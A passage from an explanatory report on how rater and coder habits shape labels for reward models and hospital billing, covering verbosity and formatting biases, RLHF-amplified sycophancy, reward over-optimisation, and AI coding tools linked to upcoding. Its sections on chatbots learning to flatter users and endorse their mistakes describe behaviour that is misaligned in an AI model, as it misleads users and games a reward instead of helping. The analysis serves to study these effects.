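Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the least consistent raters from a second dataset, of harm ratings, reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Inconsistent raters tended to see less harm, which they take as a sign that inconsistency biases the labels. But someone who gives almost every prompt a 100 will look very consistent even without reading carefully. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove some thoughtful ones who use more of the scale.

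Consistency also can't show that raters are answering the same question. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could repeat their own choices perfectly and still disagree with the other when comparing a warm answer with a detailed one. A developer who treated this as a clash of values might train a separate model for each rater, when clearer instructions might have been enough.

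## Do reward models learn the habits of their rater pool?

A reward model will learn to favor long answers if its raters usually choose them. It is harder to know how much of what the model learns would change if different people labeled its data.

A habit can belong to one rater or to a rater pool, which is a group of raters with the same instructions and employer. Researchers have tested for individual habits by checking whether a model does worse on work by people who contributed none of its training data.

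### Tests on unfamiliar people

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), an early test, examined three datasets in which a few paid workers had written most of the examples. Telling a language model who had written each example raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 percent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 percent on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The gain on the third, a smaller set of common-sense questions, could have been due to chance.

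The researchers then trained the model without any examples from five of the less prolific writers and tested it on those writers' examples. They repeated this with five sets of writers. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in only about half the cases.

Geva and colleagues tested whether some people just write harder questions by moving up to 30 percent of a prolific writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's other questions rose by 10 to 20 points on two of the datasets, so the main problem had been the lack of that writer's questions in training, not their difficulty. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which had far more examples and more writers.

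Ratings of chatbot answers identify the rater much less clearly than text identifies its writer, because a rater only picks one of two machine-written responses and adds no favorite phrasings that a model could recognize. A standard reward model therefore usually can't identify the rater whose choice it is predicting. It learns something like an average of the raters' habits, weighted toward those who labeled the most pairs.

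OpenAI ran a similar test on reward models for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers split their raters into five groups, trained a reward model on labels from four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of raters they had trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of raters they had not trained on 69.6 percent of the time.

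Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the models lost about an eighth of their advantage over guessing (2.8 of 22.4 points). Two of OpenAI's raters agreed 72.6 percent of the time, so a reward model could predict the choices of a rater it hadn't been trained on almost as well as another rater's choices would have. This is good evidence that the models had learned mostly what the raters had in common.

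### Why a small gap can hide a shared habit

The raters' shared habits may have come from how OpenAI chose and instructed them rather than from good judgment. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. The researchers also wrote the instructions that all the contractors worked from and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

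Suppose these instructions lead every rater to choose the more cautious of two answers 80 percent of the time, while the chatbot's users would choose it only half the time. A reward model that always scores the cautious answer higher will correctly predict 80 percent of choices for training raters and unfamiliar raters alike, so the gap is zero, but it will correctly predict only half of users' choices.

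Something like this may have happened with InstructGPT. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about what one can know. They suspect that this led raters to favor hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. They didn't test the explanation, and they couldn't have tested it by comparing groups of raters who had all read the same instructions.

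OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. But they came from the same vendors, and InstructGPT followed requests so much better that people with quite different tastes could all have preferred it.

The Calgary coders differed little from one another, yet their managers thought the whole group had become less likely to record minor diagnoses. A model trained on the codes assigned by half of them would probably have predicted the other half's codes well and still have learned a local convention.

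### What raters choose in different datasets

Finding the habits that a rater pool shares requires comparing it with another pool. A preference dataset roughly corresponds to a hospital. Its raters correspond to the coders, its instructions to local coding conventions, the users' requests to the patients, and the AI responses to the doctors' notes.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, built a tool for such comparisons. For each pair of responses, an AI model judges which one shows more of a trait, such as structured formatting or politeness, or whether the trait is irrelevant. The tool then measures how closely these judgments match the raters' choices:

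strength = κ × share of pairs on which the comparison is possible

Kappa here is calculated with chance agreement set at 50 percent. Strength is positive when raters tended to choose the response with more of the trait and negative when they tended to reject it.

The researchers applied the tool to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare anonymous chatbots, and to MultiPref. In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo all judged the same pairs.

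| Trait | Arena users | MultiPref experts | MultiPref non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.22 to 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.27 to −0.26 | −0.32 to −0.31 | −0.32 |

If one response in every pair was more verbose and there were no ties, a strength of 0.16 would mean that Arena users chose the more verbose response 58 percent of the time. MultiPref's non-experts, at 0.37, would have chosen it 68.5 percent of the time.

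Raters in PRISM also favored long, confident and accurate responses, but they preferred polite language and avoided casual language more than Arena users did. PRISM's roughly 8,000 conversations are mostly about controversial subjects and values. People may just care more about politeness when they argue about religion than when they ask for a recipe.

The politeness result is also less certain than the others because politeness is hard to measure. When two of the researchers judged a sample of pairs, they agreed on whether politeness was relevant only slightly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.09). In a separate comparison of chatbots, Google's Gemini judged GPT-5-Chat more polite than GPT-4o, while Anthropic's Claude judged it less polite.

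### Different raters or different responses?

These numbers can differ even when the raters' tastes are identical. Suppose the same people choose the longer response 65 percent of the time whenever two responses differ noticeably in length, which gives a kappa of 0.3. The strength is then 0.24 in a dataset where 80 percent of the pairs differ noticeably in length, and 0.12 in one where 40 percent do. Someone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the first dataset's raters liked long answers twice as much as the second's.

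*What's In My Human Feedback?*, a study of seven preference datasets, distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. If both responses to every request are polite, the raters' choices don't reveal whether they value politeness.

The requests also differ between datasets, much as patients differ between hospitals. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, used a language model to sort the requests in several public datasets. Requests for information made up 51 percent of HelpSteer but 37 percent of ORPO, where 29 percent were math problems. A rater may care a great deal about formatting in a long explanation but not at all in a one-line calculation.

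Djuhera and colleagues also checked the labels with a separate reward model. In four of the five datasets, it scored the chosen response higher in only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. They treat the other pairs as likely mistakes in the datasets. But the outside model may have its own habits, as an auditor from another hospital might. GPT-4 also supplied some of the labels, so these figures are weak evidence about human raters.

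MultiPref avoids most of these problems because all its raters judged the same responses. The two sets of expert labels were very similar, as were the two sets of non-expert labels. Experts and non-experts differed by about 0.06 on verbosity, which is a real difference between kinds of rater. The verbosity gap between Arena users and MultiPref's human raters was much larger, at 0.14 to 0.21, but it could come from the requests, the responses, the instructions or how each project found its raters.

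*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that relabeling the harmful examples in Arena data improved safety by 37 percent, with no loss in general performance. Relabeling leaves the requests and responses unchanged, so the improvement must come from the labels. But this doesn't show that another company's raters would have labeled those examples better.

### Agreement with the user in three datasets

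Chatbots often tell people what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. One common explanation is that raters like responses that agree with the user, and reward models learn this preference. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether raters have this preference, using three datasets from different rater pools.

For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, paid workers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena's voters were real users. For Community Alignment, part of a project to study differences in values, raters in five countries each compared four responses. An AI grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing their claim.

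| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and ties explain some of the differences between them. With ties excluded, raters chose the more agreeable response 58.8 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and 58.9 percent in Chatbot Arena. The figure for Community Alignment was 52.5 percent, close to the 50 percent that would indicate no preference. Its raters seem to have favored agreement less, at least for the requests and responses they saw.

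Bhattacharjee and colleagues also sorted the users' claims by whether they were valid, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. On valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 points in Community Alignment. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users were therefore much more likely than the other raters to choose the response that supported someone who was in the wrong.

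The researchers suggest that the way each project collected its labels helps explain this. A person voting on their own conversation may enjoy being told they are right, while someone in a study of values may think harder about what makes a good answer. This is plausible, but the three groups read different requests and responses. If the challenging answers in one dataset happened to be rude, its raters would also seem to prefer agreement, even if they only disliked the rudeness.

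The study offers more direct evidence that instructions can matter, although the rater was an AI model. The researchers wrote pairs of scoring instructions, one emphasizing a value such as empathy or social harmony and one suppressing it, and trained copies of a small chatbot on the resulting scores. Emphasizing a value raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing it. But the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and values drawn at random moved the result in both directions.

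### Training on one group and testing on another

Few studies train a model on one group's labels and test it on another's. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) does this for judgments about online moderation. Raters saw two similar, often offensive comments about different groups, such as men and women, and judged whether a moderator should treat both comments alike.

Models sometimes predicted a group's labels better when trained on a different group's labels, which we would not expect if they simply learned the outlook of the people who labeled their data. A model trained on white raters' labels did, as expected, predict other labels from white raters better, with 66.5 percent accuracy compared with 58.1 percent for a model trained on non-white raters' labels. (These figures average the accuracy on each of the two possible answers, so guessing would score 50.) But the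 model trained on white raters' labels was also slightly better at predicting non-white raters' labels, at 58.4 percent against 55.6. Similarly, a model trained on labels from people under 38 predicted older people's answers better than one trained on older people's labels did.

Models trained on labels from different sexes, races and age groups still differed significantly in accuracy on a common set of test labels. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data from each group and the level of disagreement within it may explain some of the pattern. A model trained on more plentiful or more consistent labels may predict everyone's labels better, whatever the opinions of the group that supplied them.

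Another reason to be cautious about these results is that the models predicted what raters thought the average American would say, because there were too few labels of the raters' own opinions. People in different groups could easily give similar answers to that question while disagreeing personally.

The researchers also recruited half of their new raters through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and half through Prolific, another website for paid studies. They combined the two sets of labels because the raters had similar backgrounds and their answers varied by similar amounts. But two groups can vary equally and still lean in opposite directions. If 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other call a decision unfair, both groups have the same amount of internal disagreement.

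### Do reward models like what people like?

A reward model could also have biases that its raters lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, or vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

To make a pair of responses that differ in length, a language model rewrites an ordinary answer to be wordier, then rewrites the wordy version to be shorter again. Rewriting may also introduce other changes, such as a smoother tone, so the researchers compare the two rewrites with each other and set aside the original.

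Three people judged each of 100 pairs for every feature. The researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores from four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork. They also tested three commercial chatbots as judges. Across the five features, a model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases.

Some of that conflict is probably noise in the human judgments. If each person goes with their usual preference 80 percent of the time, a majority of three will go against that preference in about 10 percent of cases, and a perfect model would appear wrong about as often.

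The reward models disagreed with people most often about jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. They disagreed about list formatting in only about 15 percent, because people liked the lists too. This fits the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one response had a list or similar structure, it was preferred 65.5 percent of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4 percent of the time.

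A weak tendency in the labels can produce a much stronger one in a model's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response with a 54.4 percent chance of winning has a score only about 0.18 points higher:

log(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18

In ordinary pairs, differences in accuracy or relevance would usually outweigh such a small lead. But the two rewrites are meant to differ only in jargon, so a model that had learned exactly this lead would always score the version with more jargon higher. Its choices would look far more extreme than the raters', even though it had estimated their tendency correctly. Coding software with a fixed cutoff exaggerates in the same way when it assigns a code to every chart because human coders assigned it to most of them.

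This arithmetic can't fully explain the result for vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that vagueness had about the same relationship to people's choices in the training sample as in the new judgments, but the models still often scored the vague version higher when people didn't prefer it. The models may have learned to reward breadth, and a vague answer seems broad because it touches on many points. If so, the bias came from how the models generalized, and a different rater pool might not have removed it.

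Any habits a reward model learns from the Skywork collection are also hard to attribute to one group of raters, because the collection combines several datasets. One of them, OffsetBias, was designed to counteract biases in AI judges.

### A correction that overshoots

To reduce these biases, the researchers created new training examples from pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected response and kept the original winner as the preferred response. Further training on such pairs teaches a reward model to associate jargon with rejected responses.

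This lowered the average rate of conflict with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The benefit was very uneven:

| Feature | Change in conflict with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Before the correction, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering responses less often. They had not been overvaluing either feature, so training them to avoid lists and flattery moved them further from the human majority.

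Nobody judged the new pairs, and the researchers assumed that adding the feature did not turn a losing response into a winner. That assumption will sometimes be wrong for lists. The method replaces the raters' habits with the researchers' opinion of which habits are bad, so it needs a separate check of what people prefer. Even that check may not be enough for flattery, because people can like a response that misleads them.

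### The missing experiment

Direct evidence supports three claims. A reward model can predict the judgments of new raters from the same pool almost as well as those of the raters it learned from. Experts and non-experts who judge the same responses differ somewhat in how much they favor length and formatting. Changing the labels on the same responses can change how a chatbot behaves.

The larger claim, that two companies' raters would produce noticeably different reward models from the same material, still rests mostly on an analogy with hospitals. Hospitals have different conventions, and coding models often do worse when moved from one hospital to another. But hospitals also have different payers and separate staffs, while AI companies may recruit raters through the same few vendors, so their rater pools could be more alike than hospitals are. The pools could also be less alike, because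 raters, unlike medical coders, have no official rulebook for deciding which answer is better.

A direct test would have raters from several organizations label the same pairs of responses, each group following its own employer's instructions. Two coding teams have done the equivalent for the 110 ACI-Bench notes. MultiPref comes close to this test for preference labels, but all its raters worked on one project.

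Each pair would need at least two raters from each organization, because raters disagree even within a pool, as HealthBench's physicians did. Suppose two raters from the same organization agree on 73 percent of pairs. If raters from different organizations also agree on 73 percent, there is little sign of a company habit. If they agree on only 65 percent, differences between the organizations are adding to the disagreement.

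Researchers could then train a separate reward model on each organization's labels and count how often the models disagree about which response is better. They would also need to train several models on random halves of one organization's labels, since two models can disagree just because they were trained on different examples.

Finally, some raters in each organization could label a new batch of pairs using another organization's instructions. If their choices moved toward those of the other organization's raters, the difference would lie mainly in the instructions, which a company can rewrite quickly. If their choices stayed the same, the difference would more likely lie in who the company hires and how it trains them.

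## What happens when a system is optimised against such labels?

Many hospitals now use AI to search patients' charts for billable diagnoses, and AI companies train chatbots to produce responses that a reward model scores highly. In both cases, a system searches for outputs that a labeling rule rewards. A flaw in the rule may matter little while busy people apply it by hand, but it can matter much more once software searches every chart or training repeatedly adjusts a chatbot to raise its score.

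### How software finds more diagnoses

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of tool. Ambient listening software turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a note, which makes the chart longer and more detailed. Coding software then scans the notes, laboratory results and problem lists and proposes more diagnoses, including some that would move the stay into a higher-paying DRG.

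Suppose 100 women at a hospital have a slightly low blood count after giving birth. A coder can't record anemia from the laboratory result alone, but may ask the doctor whether the result mattered. Busy coders might ask about only 40 of the women, while software could ask about all 100. If the doctors always say yes, the number of anemia codes rises from 40 to 100. The patients and the rules haven't changed, and all 60 new codes may be defensible.

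This happens if the software finds missing diagnoses that increase payment more often than it finds unsupported ones to delete, even if nobody trained it to maximize revenue. Vendors do advertise the financial results, though. HLTH (2026) reports that SmarterDx markets a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, and that McLaren Health Care gained $11.3 million a year in revenue from its coding software.

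### The $942 million estimate

In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, estimated that a rise in complex coding had added $942 million to its members' costs in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, according to The News International's *AI tools for health generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (2026). Over that time, the share of hospital stays coded as medically complex rose from 37 to 40 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about $650 million of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses that moved stays into higher-paying groups.

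The association argues that if patients had really been sicker, hospitals would have treated them more. Its main example is anemia, which hospitals recorded much more often without a corresponding increase in blood transfusions.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. The association notes that complex coding grew while more than 60 percent of hospital systems began using AI coding tools, but many other things changed in those years. Neither Bot Mutiny nor The News International explains how the analysts decided which hospitals used AI. The association's release names no hospitals or vendors, and its head of data science, Luke Chalker, told CNBC that "multiple factors" contribute to coding intensity. The $942 million is therefore better read as an estimate of what more complex coding cost, whatever caused it.

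The association also has a stake in the answer because its members pay these bills. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, accepted that some of the new coding may be correct but thought "technology-enabled upcoding" more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*). Hashmi asked why two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge, but hospitals coded differently from one another long before they had AI, partly because of local conventions and payment.

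### What the insurers' earlier study measured

The September analysis builds on earlier research by the association, including the March 2026 study by Wennberg and colleagues, which describes its methods in more detail. They sorted hospitals by how fast their complex coding had grown, not by whether they used AI, then pointed out that the growth coincided with the spread of AI tools. Their evidence for that spread comes from national surveys and from press releases by vendors and hospitals.

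In the fastest-growing tenth of hospitals, the share of stays coded as complex rose from 46.8 percent in spring 2022 to 59.8 percent in early 2025. At the others, it rose from 51.2 to 55.4 percent. More than half of the increase at the fastest-growing hospitals came by the end of 2023, when their share had reached 54.2 percent. The researchers say early adopters deployed AI more heavily in 2024 and 2025, so AI may have sped up a trend that had already begun.

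To estimate the cost, the researchers compared actual spending with what insurers would have paid if the mix of simple and complex stays had not changed. Suppose a simple stay costs $10,000 and a complex one $15,000, and the complex share of 1,000 stays rises from 50 to 55 percent. The method gives an added cost of 50 × $5,000 = $250,000, whether the extra complex stays come from AI, more careful human coders or sicker patients.

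The results for new mothers are more informative. Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by whether the share of births with an anemia code had grown by more than 30 percent.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High-growth hospitals: anemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| High-growth hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
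| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Transfusions at the high-growth hospitals did not rise as fast as the codes. If they had, they would have reached about 2.5 percent. So the newly coded women were probably less ill, on average, than those coded earlier. The new codes may still be correct, because many women with mild anemia need iron rather than blood.

The best evidence of wrong codes comes from a single hospital system, where the share of maternity stays with an anemia code rose from 2.9 to 23.5 percent between 2022 and 2024. An insurer had its own obstetrician audit some of these cases and found that fewer than 20 percent met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. The insurer chose one of the most extreme systems in the country, so the audit doesn't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

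### The case for earlier under-coding

Hospitals say their patients have become sicker, which may explain part of the overall trend. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) attributes 19 percent of the growth in hospital expenses from 2019 to 2024 to sicker, more complex patients. But this is a poor explanation for the maternity figures, because anemia is unlikely to have tripled in three years among new mothers at one group of hospitals while hardly changing elsewhere.

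Companies that sell billing software say their tools correct years of under-documentation, according to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. The insurers' own numbers partly support this claim. The high-growth hospitals started with about half the anemia rate of the others (4.0 versus 7.9 percent), though they also gave fewer transfusions. If they had been missing cases that other hospitals recorded, 3.9 points of their 8.3-point increase could be catching up. The remaining 4.4 points took them well past the other hospitals, so catching up is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

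A hospital could also catch up quickly without AI. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that some hospitals' documentation teams don't review maternity charts at all, but those that do often record this kind of anemia, especially after cesarean births. A hospital that started reviewing these charts in 2023 would therefore show a sudden jump in recorded cases.

Even the badly failing hospital system may have missed cases in 2022. If exactly 20 percent of its later codes were valid, about 4.7 percent of its maternity patients had the condition, more than the 2.9 percent it had coded in 2022. The system could have gone from recording too few cases to far too many. To check this, auditors would need random samples of charts from both years, including charts without the code.

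The two sides could also both be right. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate but that some "clinically just don't really matter," as Bot Mutiny reports. In that case, insurers would pay more for the same care even though every new code is accurate, as can happen when Medicare pays private plans.

The hospitals accuse insurers of the same behavior. The American Hospital Association cites a MedPAC estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to private Medicare plans. The estimate is a good reason not to treat the insurers as neutral, though it doesn't rebut the evidence about hospitals.

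In October 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products, reported that AI note-taking and billing tools are raising health care costs, a conclusion similar to the insurers' (Bruce, 2026, *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*). One health system took in an extra $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. This is close to the $13,000 per clinician that one vendor of listening software claims, according to Wennberg and colleagues. Higher revenue doesn't show that the codes are wrong, since doctors who spend less time typing might see more patients.

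Whatever the cause, the anemia code has changed as a training label at the high-growth hospitals, much as the sepsis code did earlier. A model trained on their 2022 records would learn to assign the anemia code much less often than one trained on their 2025 records.

### How training enlarges a small preference

When developers train a chatbot against a reward model, they can measure the search more exactly than anyone can in a hospital. They usually reward the chatbot for high scores but subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the version they started with:

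objective = average reward − c × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model's choices have moved from the base model's. If base(y) is the probability that the base model gives response y, and π(y) is the new model's probability, KL is the average of log(π(y) / base(y)) over the responses the new model produces. The coefficient c sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

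At the best possible balance, shifting a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A no longer helps. The shift changes the reward in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty in proportion to

c × [log(π(A) / base(A)) − log(π(B) / base(B))]

Setting these equal and rearranging gives

π(A) / π(B) = [base(A) / base(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / c)

This is true of every pair of responses if the new probability of each is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / c).

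Now suppose the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any response that contains a list. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the version with the list 55 percent of the time if two responses were otherwise equal, because sigmoid(0.2) is about 0.55. Suppose also that half of the base model's responses contain lists, and that the rest of the reward is unrelated to whether they do. The rest of the reward then affects both groups equally and cancels out. With c set to 0.1, the odds of a list become

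1 × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 7.39

The chatbot will therefore use lists in 7.39 / 8.39, or about 88 percent, of its responses. Other coefficients give very different results:

| Penalty coefficient, c | Responses with a list |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With a coefficient of 1, the chatbot uses lists as often as raters chose them. With smaller coefficients, it uses them much more often. Only the strength of the optimization differs between rows, and the raters' preference for lists is equally slight in all of them.

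At 0.1, the chatbot stops at 88 percent because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. Going from 50 to 88 percent adds 0.076 to the average reward and 0.033 to the penalty. Going from 50 to 100 percent would add 0.100 to the reward and 0.069 to the penalty, a smaller net gain.

Real training only approximates this result, because developers stop before reaching the optimum and no model can represent every possible set of probabilities. Features of real responses are also rarely independent. If responses with lists tend to be more accurate, training for accuracy will produce more lists even if lists themselves add nothing to the score.

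If users like lists as much as the raters did, an increase in lists will leave most of them better off. But if raters favored lists because they were quicker to check, training will turn the raters' shortcut into a chatbot's regular style.

### Agreement with a user who is wrong

Agreement with false beliefs is a more serious case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same formula to work out when training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's mistake. Training does this when the average of exp(reward / c) is higher for responses that agree with the user than for responses that correct the user.

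The size of the change also depends on how often the base model already agrees with a particular false claim. If it agrees half the time, training produces many responses of both kinds, and a biased reward can reinforce the ones that agree. A model that is confident of the right answer almost never agrees, so a biased reward has few such responses to reinforce and much less effect.

Raters don't have to prefer agreement in most comparisons for the reward to favor it, nor is a majority always enough. Suppose an agreeing response beats nine out of ten corrections 60 percent of the time but beats the tenth, an excellent one, only 1 percent of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons overall. Yet the average log-odds, which determine the gap in average reward, are

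0.9 × log(0.6 / 0.4) + 0.1 × log(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −0.09

The reward model would therefore score corrections slightly higher than agreement on average. Simply counting how often raters preferred agreement can give the wrong prediction about which scores higher.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure." For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

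They then tested a simpler kind of optimization, in which a chatbot writes several responses and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Choosing from more responses makes the optimization stronger. It made the selected response more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favored agreement, and more likely to correct the mistake on the other questions.

This is good evidence for the link between reward and behavior. It is weaker evidence on whether raters caused the problem, because the experiment started with finished reward models. A reward model can also favor agreement because it generalized badly from sound labels, as may have happened with vagueness. The researchers also instructed the chatbot to agree or to correct, and responses written under those instructions may differ in other ways that affect their scores.

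Other evidence does point to the raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimizing against preference models sometimes made responses less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. According to public accounts cited by Shapira and colleagues, such failures came from giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

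### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Optimisation can help at first and do harm later. Suppose half of a chatbot's responses correct the user's mistake and score 1. The other half agree with the mistake. Of these, nine-tenths score 0, but one-tenth are so charming that they score 2. Corrections score much higher on average (1 against 0.2), but the highest-scoring responses all agree with the mistake.

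| | Base model | Trained with c = 1 | Trained with c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.94 |
| Responses that correct the user | 50% | 62% | 6% |

Mild optimization mostly removes the bad responses that score 0, so the chatbot corrects people more often. Strong optimization favors the few responses with the highest scores, which are all wrong. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it rise steadily.

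Optimising a system against a reward model trained on labels can eventually make its output worse by the raters' own standard, a problem researchers call reward over-optimisation. In a 2022 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a system against a smaller model, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. The large model's labels were perfectly consistent, so the decline must have come from errors the smaller models made in learning to predict them, rather than from careless or biased raters. Better labels would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

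Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that over-optimization could change the effects they predict, because their theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data. In practice, the chatbot can exploit both the raters' habits and the reward model's mistakes, and nobody can tell from the score alone which it has exploited.

### Hospitals know what pays

Billing differs from AI training in who does the optimising. Hospital managers know that a complication raises the payment, and they buy software partly because its vendor promises more revenue. They can also decline to use it, or tell staff to reject codes that add money but have little to do with a patient's care. They commit fraud if they knowingly submit false diagnoses.

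During training, an algorithm calculates how small changes to a chatbot's parameters would affect the reward, then changes them in the direction that raises it. The chatbot gains nothing from a high score and doesn't need to know that raters like agreement. Its developers may not know either, so flattery can become more common without anyone deciding that it should. When a hospital's anemia codes rise eightfold, by contrast, there are people who could notice the increase, and they benefit if they overlook it.

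Insurers also fight back. Whaley describes an "administrative arms race" between hospitals and insurers, and hospitals complain that insurers use automated systems to deny claims or pay for a less severe condition. An unsupported code may therefore earn nothing. A reward model, by contrast, usually stays fixed while the chatbot trains against it, so a flattering response that scores well will keep scoring just as well however often the chatbot uses it.

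The KL penalty, which discourages a chatbot from departing from its old behavior, has no close equivalent in a hospital. Coders' limited time used to restrain the search for diagnoses, but AI has largely removed that restraint. Audits also restrain it, by penalizing codes that the chart doesn't support. The KL penalty, by contrast, applies whether the new response is a flattering falsehood or a correction the base model would rarely have made.

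## How can labeler practice be detected and reduced?

A developer can look for labeling habits before training by having several people label the same items. Disagreements may reveal careless slips and individual quirks, but a habit that all the labelers share produces no disagreement.

### What the labels alone can reveal

Suppose five coders each decide whether a patient has heart failure, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are:

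10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20 percent to 5.8 percent.

A simple vote gives careless and careful coders equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. The paper was about errors in patient records, and researchers still use its method. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies it to anesthetists' ratings of patients' health.

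The method assumes that each chart has one true answer, which nobody has seen. For a yes-or-no code, it works like this:

1. Estimate the probability that each patient has the condition, usually from the share of coders who recorded it.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate how common the condition is and how often each coder records it when it is present and when it is absent. If three charts have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, they contain two expected cases. A coder who recorded the condition only on the first chart found 0.9 / 2, or 45 percent.
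3. Use the coders' rates to recalculate the probability for each chart.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, two good coders can outvote three poor ones. Suppose half of all patients have the condition, coders A and B are right 95 percent of the time, and C, D and E are right 60 percent of the time. If only A and B record the condition, the two possible answers have these weights:

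present: 0.5 × 0.95² × 0.4³ ≈ 0.0289

absent: 0.5 × 0.05² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0003

The probability that the patient has the condition is 0.0289 / (0.0289 + 0.0003), or about 99 percent.

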